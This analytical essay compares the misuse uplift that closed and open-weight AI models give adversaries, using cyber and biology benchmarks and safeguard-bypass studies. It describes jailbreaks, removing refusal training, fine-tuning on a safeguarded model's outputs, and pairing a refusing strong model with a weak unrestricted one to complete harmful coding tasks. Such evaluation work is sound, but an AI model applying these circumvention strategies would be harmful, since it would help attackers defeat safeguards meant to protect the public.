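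On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. The safeguards would have to cut Opus 4.8's score by more than 44% before an adversary did better with GLM-5.2. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Cut needed to match GLM-5.2 | Capture-the-flag score | Cut needed to match GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | – | 39.3% | – |
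| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 44% | 48.4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 47% | 70.5% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 63% | 65.6% | 40% |

Imperfect safeguards can still make the stronger model the worse choice for an adversary. On capture-the-flag challenges, Opus 4.8 would lose its advantage if its safeguards stopped about a fifth of its successes. The share they must stop grows with the gap in ability, so safeguards have to work better on the most capable models. The true thresholds may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because the closed models kept their refusal training during the tests and might have scored better without it. The capture-the-flag scores have a margin of error of about three points. The calculation also assumes that the adversary uses one model for everything.

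CAISI tested models on ten ExploitBench tasks with all the developers' usual safeguards running. It counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model refused or a filter blocked it. This count measures when help stops, but not how much the adversary has gained by then. A model stopped at message 20 has probably not produced anything useful, while one stopped at message 250 may already have produced a working exploit. Since ExploitBench gives partial credit, an evaluator could instead score what the model had achieved by the time it was stopped. That would put its capability with safeguards on the same scale as its unrestricted capability.

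Controlling who can use a model is another way to limit its reachable capability. Anthropic at first gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which has the highest ExploitBench score in the table. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the aim was to give defenders a head start, and that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. For adversaries outside the programme, the model's reachable capability was zero, regardless of how it would have responded to harmful requests. An evaluator comparing the models adversaries can choose between should therefore leave such a model out, or include it only to estimate what theft or careless vetting could expose.

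Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, although CAISI's and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with it. The Claude result shows that the models' safeguards hold against simple attacks. They might still fail against a determined red team, since AISI eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

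### The quality of answers obtained despite safeguards

Bypass rates like these measure how often a model responds, but they don't show whether the response is as good as one the model would have given freely. A request worded to get around safeguards may leave out details the model needs or add material that distracts it. The model may appear to comply but give only a vague answer. If a filter stops the response partway, the adversary may get an incomplete answer with no indication of what is missing.

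In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues graded jailbreaks on how specific and convincing the model's answers were, as well as on whether it refused. Many earlier tests had counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model failed to refuse, even if its answer was useless. They also tried the jailbreaks on a model that already complied with harmful requests, so any decline in its answers had to come from the jailbreak itself. The jailbreaks that worked best against refusals tended to make the model less capable.

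Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss more directly in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Harmful answers are hard to mark for correctness, so they made models refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known. They used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and compared the models' accuracy with their original accuracy. Accuracy fell consistently, by as much as 92% on mathematics. But an adversary would avoid the worst jailbreak, so the loss from the best one is a better guide to the actual protection.

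In more recent tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI's graders checked what share of the relevant keywords each answer contained. The most effective jailbreak tended to reduce that share on malicious cyber requests, and CAISI saw a similar pattern in biology. Keywords are a crude measure, since an answer can contain all the right terms and still be wrong. The decline may also come partly from the model giving general replies to avoid specific ones, but a vague answer is a poor result for the adversary either way.

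Critics of this argument expect the loss to shrink as models improve, because a more capable model should be better at understanding an awkwardly worded request and answering it coherently. If so, the protection that comes from a model's difficulty with such requests will fade, and developers shouldn't rely on it.

Some of Brown and colleagues' results support this view. OpenAI's o3-mini refused few of their biology questions and scored 78% when they asked directly. With six methods of getting around refusals, it scored between 81% and 86%. If those methods made its answers worse, avoiding refusals more than made up for it. However, the test was lenient. The model only had to recognise the right answer to multiple-choice questions, and each method could query it up to twelve times per question. The loss in quality could be much larger when the model has to write out a long procedure in which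 every step must be right.

The best way to settle the matter would be to give the same tasks to a current model's helpful-only and deployed versions and grade both sets of answers for correctness. The loss would be the difference in accuracy on tasks where red-teamers got the deployed version to respond. The evaluator would have to compare the versions on only those tasks, since the tasks that safeguards let through may be easier than the rest.

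Even a moderate loss in answer quality can change which model is more useful to an adversary. Suppose red-teamers get the strong model, which completes 80 of 100 tasks without safeguards, to respond to 60% of requests, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. An evaluator who assumed its answers were as good as ever would expect 48 successes. If the answers are right only three-quarters as often as usual, it would complete only 36 tasks, not far above the weaker model's 30. A novice may complete fewer than 36, because they have to recognise which answers the safeguards have spoiled.

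## What the weaker model can do without safeguards

The weaker model is in some ways easier to measure than the stronger one, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. But an adversary can remove the published model's refusals, train it further or connect it to better tools. An evaluator who tests only the published version may therefore score the weaker model too low.

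### Testing the version an adversary could make

Refusals cause the most obvious errors in measuring what a model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the expert benchmark of about 20%.

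Removing refusals can leave a model's general ability largely intact, as Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss, though some modified models have become measurably less capable.

An evaluator can also underestimate a model's ability for reasons unrelated to refusals. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10% lower without an answer format that Z.ai supplied. This is under-elicitation, or getting less out of a model than a determined user could.

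Under-elicitation distorts a comparison when it affects one model more than the other. Suppose a closed model scores 60% after weeks of careful preparation, while an open-weight model scores 35% as downloaded and would score 45% with the same care. The evaluator would report a gap of 25 points, but the gap is 15 points for an adversary who prepares the open-weight model equally carefully. A developer comparing its new open-weight model with existing ones will overestimate the added danger if it prepares its own model carefully but tests the others as downloaded.

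The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark gives some idea of how much removing refusals affects a model's compliance. In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each request stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. The testers asked only once, even if the model refused.

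The models refused 57% of the requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. They complied with 17% of requests with an openly harmful purpose and 42% of those with a research purpose. The testers ran equivalent web searches as a baseline and judged that about a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what the searches found.

Third parties had removed the refusal training from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the other models, open weights alone did not predict a poor result. Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked among the safest alongside Anthropic's closed model Claude. An adversary could still modify Falcon3 in the same way, so its good result applies only to the published version.

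The compliance figures measure only willingness, and the pilot's evidence on ability is harder to interpret. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. Each model gave about 90 responses, so a single such answer doesn't show how reliably the model would help someone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

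Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to measure the model's ability directly by building the most dangerous versions it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build one as good from scratch.

The researchers trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then made a biology version, using specialist data and extra training in using a web browser. They also made a cyber version, which they trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a terminal with standard security tools.

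For biology, they compared the result with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which shows o3's unrestricted capability. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
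| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

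The biology version beat the expert benchmark only on the long written answers. Relative to experts, it did worst at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill. The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the released version, o3 ranks first on that test too.

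SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four further question sets. On average, the modified versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss and found that no open-weight model was consistently ahead in biology.

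These comparisons favour gpt-oss, because the other open-weight models received no extra training and, in OpenAI's own tests, no web browser. That strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss was only a small advance on models people could already download, which was part of the reason OpenAI published it. But the test is a poor guide to the worst someone could do with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, because the team didn't try to make dangerous versions of them.

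The extra training achieved much less in cyber. The cyber version's improvement on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges was smaller than the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to how much room each version had to improve. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not help there. The cyber version made no attempt to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. More practice with security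 challenges did little to correct them.

The researchers also estimated what an adversary could achieve by trying again. They fitted this formula to the results:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much each new attempt adds. α would be 1 if attempts were independent, and it is lower when the model tends to repeat its mistakes. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but an intruder who fails hundreds of times on a live network is likely to be noticed.

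METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, a recommendation for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but didn't share them.

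OpenAI argued that the modified gpt-oss was below "High" because it was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below "High". Outsiders can check much of the comparison with o3, but without the missing thresholds they cannot check whether o3 was below "High". According to METR, o3 already exceeded the expert benchmarks on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures, so OpenAI's conclusion about biology depended heavily on that one skill.

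METR also notes that its reviewers were not asked to consider what would happen if a group with more resources than the assumed adversary, such as a biology start-up, retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the new weights. A novice could then download a model with abilities he could not have trained into it himself.

### Tests of newer open-weight models

Open-weight models released in 2026 are much better at the sustained work that gpt-oss failed at. In July 2026, AISI published tests of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, alongside closed models released at different times.

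AISI first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a web application. The tasks range from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. This held at all four difficulty levels, though only eight of the 70 tasks were at the highest level. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. A tight token limit might have hidden differences between models, so AISI repeated the comparison on 96 tasks with a limit 20 times higher. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

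AISI then tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models. AISI estimates that, overall, the two open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models it tested through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network attack suggests the lag is longer than seven months for that kind of work.

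AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 made early progress in simulated attacks and then failed to build on it, which could also have either cause. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

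AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, also from July 2026, has a similar limitation because CAISI did not test a version with the refusal training removed. Removing refusals would probably have changed little, since they barely affected AISI's results and GLM-5.2 did not refuse CAISI's exploit tasks. Further training might have made more difference, although it improved gpt-oss only slightly when OpenAI tried it.

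CAISI compares models by estimating each one's ability from its results on many tasks. It assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI then plots ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should complete it about 91% of the time.

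On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability is close to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. But the scale gives each model a single number for cyber, so it can't show that a model is four months behind at short tasks and nearly seven months behind at long ones.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. Because Kimi K3 had only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

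On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript software, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so a difference of two or three points between separate rounds of testing means little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 didn't either. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

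The joint assessment is preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 restricted which tests the institutes could run, and they based the model's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so these results are probably close to what an adversary could get without modifying it.

Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. This is no evidence that the lag has kept shrinking since July, but Epoch AI used different tests from AISI.

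### The price of a run

The open-weight models cost less to run than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Comparison | Network attack, 100 million tokens | Short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

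For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the model fails by chance, one of the 70 may succeed, but if it lacks a skill that the attack requires, all of them will probably stop at the same step.

The figures for short tasks are the fairer comparison, because both models always solved those tasks. On harder tasks, a model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success, because the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success. For example, a $46 attempt that works one time in ten costs $460 per success, while an $85 attempt that works six times in ten costs about $142.

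These prices are also for the developers' hosted services, which an adversary may want to avoid. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warns that real costs may differ. Someone who runs a large model privately has to buy or rent the hardware and may leave much of it idle.

### What a lag in months measures

A lag is easy to understand, and it suits AISI's purpose of estimating how long defenders have to prepare. It is the time between the release of a closed model with a given score and the release of an open-weight model that equals it. An adversary choosing between two models today needs to know something else, namely how much more the stronger one can do. The two are related roughly as follows:

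gap in ability ≈ lag × rate of progress of closed models

Suppose closed models gain two points a month on some test and open-weight models are eight months behind, so the closed models lead by 16 points. If progress then speeds up to six points a month, that lead nearly doubles to 30 points, even though the lag shrinks to five months.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the closed models in cyber ability. But two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. AISI warns that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

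A short lag can also matter a great deal if closed models cross a dangerous threshold during it. A four-month delay in getting a better model makes almost no difference to an adversary if that model completes 15% of an attack instead of 5% and no attempt succeeds with either. But if models go from never finishing the attack to finishing it regularly in those four months, the delay gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that the attack relies on. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and completed a simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through.

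The measured lag also depends on when an evaluator measures it. Open-weight models improve in steps, so the lag grows by a month every month until a better one appears. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight cyber model at its release, which is when the lag is shortest. Some new releases reduce the lag only slightly. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in cyber, although it was the most capable Chinese model at the time.

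A lag compares unrestricted capability, so it also leaves out the closed model's safeguards. Someone who could get past the safeguards on Opus 4.6 already had help at GLM-5.2's level in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 offered him little new in June. For someone who couldn't get past them, GLM-5.2 may have been the first equally capable model he could use for an attack. GLM-5.2 gives the second person much more uplift, even though the lag is four months in both cases.

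The lag also differs between subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its cyber ability was only four months behind. The gap varies even more between individual tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, there was no measurable gap between GLM-5.2 (91.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%). On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Most leading models now do well on the science questions, so a better model has little room to score higher.

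AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, and there are good reasons to expect biology to differ. A model attacking a network has to use software tools and follow a plan for hours. Most biology tests measure knowledge and judgement through written answers, and a human has to do the laboratory work. Some developers also filter biological material out of their training data, which could weaken a model's biology skills without affecting its cyber skills.

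The lag in biological capability can be unclear even when evaluators measure it directly, as they did with gpt-oss. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August. The modified gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's question sets, which suggests a lag of at least four months. It had not caught up with o3 on the laboratory-procedure tests, so the lag there was longer.

Closed models have since improved in biology as well. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the service's biological filters turned off. Both versions scored above all the human experts on SecureBio's fixed question sets, and their results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. To estimate the current lag in biology, an evaluator would have to remove the refusals from the best open-weight models, give them comparable tools, and run the same tests.

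## What changes when an adversary has both models

An adversary can use both kinds of model, though comparisons tend to rank one above the other. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can still open an account with a company that sells a stronger one. Suppose the weaker model completes 30 of 100 harmful tasks alone, the stronger model completes 5 when asked directly, and an adversary who uses both completes 55. Adding the stronger model to the weaker one then gives the adversary 25 more successes, five times as many as the stronger model gives on its own. A ranking based on each model's separate results would make the weaker model look six times as dangerous.

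### The success rate of a set of models

Let R(M) be the share of harmful tasks that an adversary completes with free use of every model in the set M. If W is the weaker model and S the stronger one, then

contribution of S = R({W, S}) − R({W})

In the example, the contribution is 55 − 30 = 25 percentage points. This is the same as Brown and colleagues' misuse uplift if the adversary may use the weak model in the attack.

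By the same method, the weaker model contributes 55 − 5 = 50 points. The two contributions add up to 75 points, although the adversary completes only 55 tasks, because a task that requires both models counts towards each of them. The 55 successes therefore cannot be split between the open-weight developer and the closed one. Either developer could truthfully say that many of the successes depended on the other's model.

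Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if having one makes the other more useful. The same distinction works for models. If R(∅) is the adversary's success rate with no model at all, the two models are complements when

R({W, S}) − R({W}) > R({S}) − R(∅)

and substitutes when the inequality is reversed. If the adversary in the example can do nothing without a model, the stronger model adds 25 points for someone who has the weaker one and only 5 points for someone who doesn't, so the models are complements. If the stronger model's five successes were all tasks that the weaker model could also do, and using both brought no others, the pair would complete 30 tasks. The models would then be substitutes, and the stronger one would add nothing.

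Safeguards partly determine whether the two models are substitutes or complements. Without safeguards, the stronger model might complete 80 of the tasks, including all 30 that the weaker one can do, so the adversary would have no use for the weaker model. Once the stronger model reliably refuses harmful requests, the weaker model becomes useful for tasks the stronger one refuses. Better refusals can therefore make the models complements while reducing the adversary's total success.

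In principle, an extra model can't lower R(M), because the adversary can ignore it, but in practice people have to recognise which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues gave their novices several strong models so that they could check one against another. About 83% of them tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. No group in the trial had only one model, so the results don't show what a second one added.

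### Testing pairs of models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, directly measured the success of pairs of models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They presented the final version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

They describe the adversary as a procedure a that has a set of models M and a yes-or-no test r, which checks whether an output is the harmful thing the adversary wants. On turn n, the procedure looks at the record τ of all earlier prompts and outputs, then chooses a prompt and a model:

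a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The adversary succeeds if the model's output passes the test, meaning r(mₙ(xₙ)) = 1. Otherwise the adversary tries again, and fails after N unsuccessful turns. If M contains a single model, this is an ordinary misuse test.

The definition needs a limit on what the adversary can do alone. Without one, someone who could already write the harmful output could have any model copy it out, and that would count as misuse. Jones and colleagues consider two situations where such a limit applies. One is automation, where a person must fix a single strategy in advance and let it run without further help. The other is a future in which models can produce things that no human could. The experiments mainly concern automation.

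In the main experiment, the adversary wanted a working program that contained a particular security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class, with three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 items. For the stronger model, they used the three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, from the small Haiku to the large Opus. They paired each version with five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral AI. GPT-4 judged whether each program did its job and contained the flaw.

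The researchers also tested each model alone, both by giving it the whole task in one request and by having it work through the same multi-step procedure that the pairs used. Without the multi-step test, they could not have told whether the gain came from the extra steps or from the second model. The table uses the higher of the two results.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus | Contribution of Opus |
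|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 10 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 39 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% | 25 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% | 6 points |

Opus alone scored zero in both controls. The Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the open-weight models nearly always answered but often couldn't write a working program. Opus and Llama 2 70B therefore complemented each other well. An evaluator testing each alone would have found a success rate of about 3% at most, but an adversary with both succeeded 43% of the time.

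The single-model scores also predicted the pairs' scores poorly. Mixtral scored highest of the five alone, but with Opus it scored lower than both Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. Its six-point gain might be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of up to three points. Evaluators who used the solo scores to decide which open-weight model deserved attention would have ranked Llama 2 70B far below Mixtral.

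In a test with 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with help from Opus. Haiku's rose from 3.8% with a single request to 10.8% when it worked through the multi-step procedure alone, and to 13.1% with help from Opus. Without the multi-step control, Haiku's whole improvement would have been credited to Opus, although most of it came from the procedure.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 from early 2024, and current open-weight models can write much better programs unaided. The experiment shows that two models which each fail a misuse test can succeed together, but its percentages are weak evidence of how well any pair available in late 2026 would do.

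Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as both kinds of model improve, but their evidence is uneven. Replacing Haiku with the much more capable Opus added four to eight points for the three best open-weight models and almost nothing for the other two. Among the open-weight models, Llama 2 70B did far better in a pair than the smaller Llama 2 models, but the 7B version beat the 13B version. Even if pairs become more successful, the stronger model's contribution may shrink, as GPT-5's did when Brown and colleagues paired it with better versions of Qwen.

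### Can a perfectly aligned model contribute to harm?

Jones and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their results, which is that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without ever producing a harmful output. "Perfectly aligned" here means that the model refuses every harmful request. The argument needs four premises:

- Some harmful tasks include work that is difficult but harmless in itself.
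- A model that refuses every harmful request will still do that harmless work.
- Once someone has done the harmless work, a weaker unaligned model can complete a task that it would otherwise fail.
- The adversary couldn't have got the harmless work done as well without the stronger model.

If all four are true of a task, the stronger model raises the adversary's chance of success, and no improvement in its refusals will prevent this. The argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues didn't try hard to jailbreak Claude, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model on some of their tasks. But developers can hope to defeat jailbreaks, and doing so would not remove the help described here.

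It is still unclear how many harmful tasks include difficult but harmless work. Much malicious software does, because most of its code is ordinary. In other tasks, the difficult part may itself be dangerous, and a model that refuses to help with that part gives real protection. In laboratory biology, the hardest part may be manual skill, which neither model can supply. Jones and colleagues tested code, images and political persuasion, so their experiments don't settle the question for biological or chemical weapons, although Brown and colleagues did find gains from pairing models on their biology questions.

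Even a truly aligned model may keep helping the adversary, because it receives only the requests sent to it and has no access to the weaker model's work, which runs on the adversary's own computer. The developer has the same difficulty, though monitoring across many conversations may reveal a pattern that no single request does. A model could avoid the problem by refusing all work that might contribute to some harm, but it would then refuse nearly everything.

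The evidence that pairs succeed where single models fail depends heavily on GPT-4's grading. No human expert checked whether the programs ran or whether the flaws were real. Jones and colleagues say that having experts mark all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and that even some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. They didn't adapt the adversary to get better grades from GPT-4, and they argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain.

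Random errors could hardly produce such a jump, but a consistent bias might account for part of it. If GPT-4 tended to overrate polished code, it would have favoured programs that Claude had helped to write. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the programming problems, which may have suited its abilities. An experiment with image generators provides some independent support, though the task was quite different. The adversary wanted explicit images, which the stronger model refused to make and the weaker one made badly. The researchers, rather than a model, graded the images in random order and without knowing which system had produced each one. On the three sets of 100 prompts, the two models together succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while the best result for a single model was 4%, 2% and 12%.

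Brown and colleagues report that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. An adversary with one of those models could ask it to do the whole task, so these examples can't show whether a model that refuses a task can still help with it. Brown and colleagues also object that Jones and colleagues never compared their method with established jailbreaks.

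This limits what anyone can learn by repeating the experiment on newer models. It doesn't undermine the original result, because the Claude 3 models did refuse. Brown and colleagues wrote their own questions to test whether having both models still helps when the tasks are serious enough for current models to refuse them. On those questions, too, an adversary with both models usually did better than one with the weaker model alone.

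A capable person could also do the harmless work without help. A professional programmer doesn't need Opus to write an ordinary program, so the stronger model might add almost nothing for that adversary. Jones and colleagues account for this in their definition by assuming a limited adversary. The stronger model still matters for novices, who can't do the work themselves, and it may let experts carry out thousands of attacks, which would take too much work to do by hand.

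The harmless help may also exist elsewhere, in a textbook, a search engine or a rival company's model. The contribution of S then has to be measured against everything else the adversary has:

contribution of S = R(M ∪ {S}) − R(M)

where M now includes the other available models. The results with Llama 2 70B show how much this can matter. An adversary who had only Llama would have gained 39 points from Opus. One who already had Haiku as well was at 39.0%, and switching to Opus would have brought only about four points more. Using both versions of Claude might have brought a larger gain, but Jones and colleagues did not test sets of three.

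When several strong models are similar, each can add very little to what an adversary could do with the others, even though losing all of them would set the adversary back a great deal. A single company that withdrew its model would achieve almost nothing, and a company that used this fact to justify a release would be right that holding back would not have changed the outcome. This reasoning is weaker when one model is well ahead of the others, because no other model can then do the most difficult harmless work. It is strongest for routine work that many models do well.

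At most, the argument shows that the stronger model makes a difference to the adversary's success. Jones and colleagues point out that a model could make the same kind of difference just by explaining server logs clearly. Such a model would also help defenders fix bugs and spot intruders. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should weigh an ability's benefits against its risks rather than withhold every ability that someone could misuse.

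An adversary can also keep benefiting from harmless answers after the conversation ends. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can narrow an open-weight model's capability gap, by about 40% in the paper's chemistry tests.

### What "safe" means for a single model

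The dispute is partly about what "safe" means. Jones and colleagues call a model safe with respect to a task if it can't do the task by itself, which is what developers usually test. By that standard, Opus and Llama 2 70B were each close to safe on the code tasks, but they were not safe when used together.

Jones and colleagues propose treating safety as a property of all the available models together. They think defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful outputs is both too strict and too lenient. A spell-checker would count as unsafe under that definition, because it will correct the spelling in a threatening letter without objecting. A very capable new model that never produced anything harmful would count as safe, even if it gave anyone with an existing open-weight model abilities that nobody had before.

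A closed model's contribution can therefore change after its release, even if the model itself does not. The contribution falls if a new open-weight model can do the same things, and rises if the new model can use the closed model's help on tasks that were previously out of reach. A developer who tested the closed model only once, before release, would miss both changes.

Testing every combination isn't realistic. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and the next release adds twenty more. Evaluators can reduce the work by pairing a new closed model with only the few best open-weight models. But in the code experiment, solo scores didn't match paired scores well, which suggests choosing the open-weight models that are best at using another model's help, an ability ordinary capability tests don't measure.

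### Models of equal capability

A second model can help an adversary even if it is no stronger than the first. An adversary with an unrestricted copy of a model's weights may still gain from the company's hosted version of the same model, which Brown and colleagues expect to be faster and have better tools.

In their example, the private copy produces about one token a second and the service produces a hundred. At those speeds, an attempt requiring 2.5 million tokens of output, the limit in AISI's short cyber tasks, would take about 29 days on the private copy and seven hours on the service. The adversary would still need the private copy for anything the service refused, but could send the rest to the service.

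A test with no time limit would miss this contribution, since both copies would eventually give the same answers. Speed also allows more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All four contributed to the estimated increase in risk from AI, and none dominated. The estimates are tentative, but they suggest measuring only the chance of success per attempt leaves out part of what a faster service provides.

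An adversary can often buy speed from other companies, which rent out suitable hardware and in some cases host open-weight models themselves. The advantage of the developer's service is then only the difference in price, convenience and risk of discovery, so evaluators need to state what hardware they assume the adversary has.

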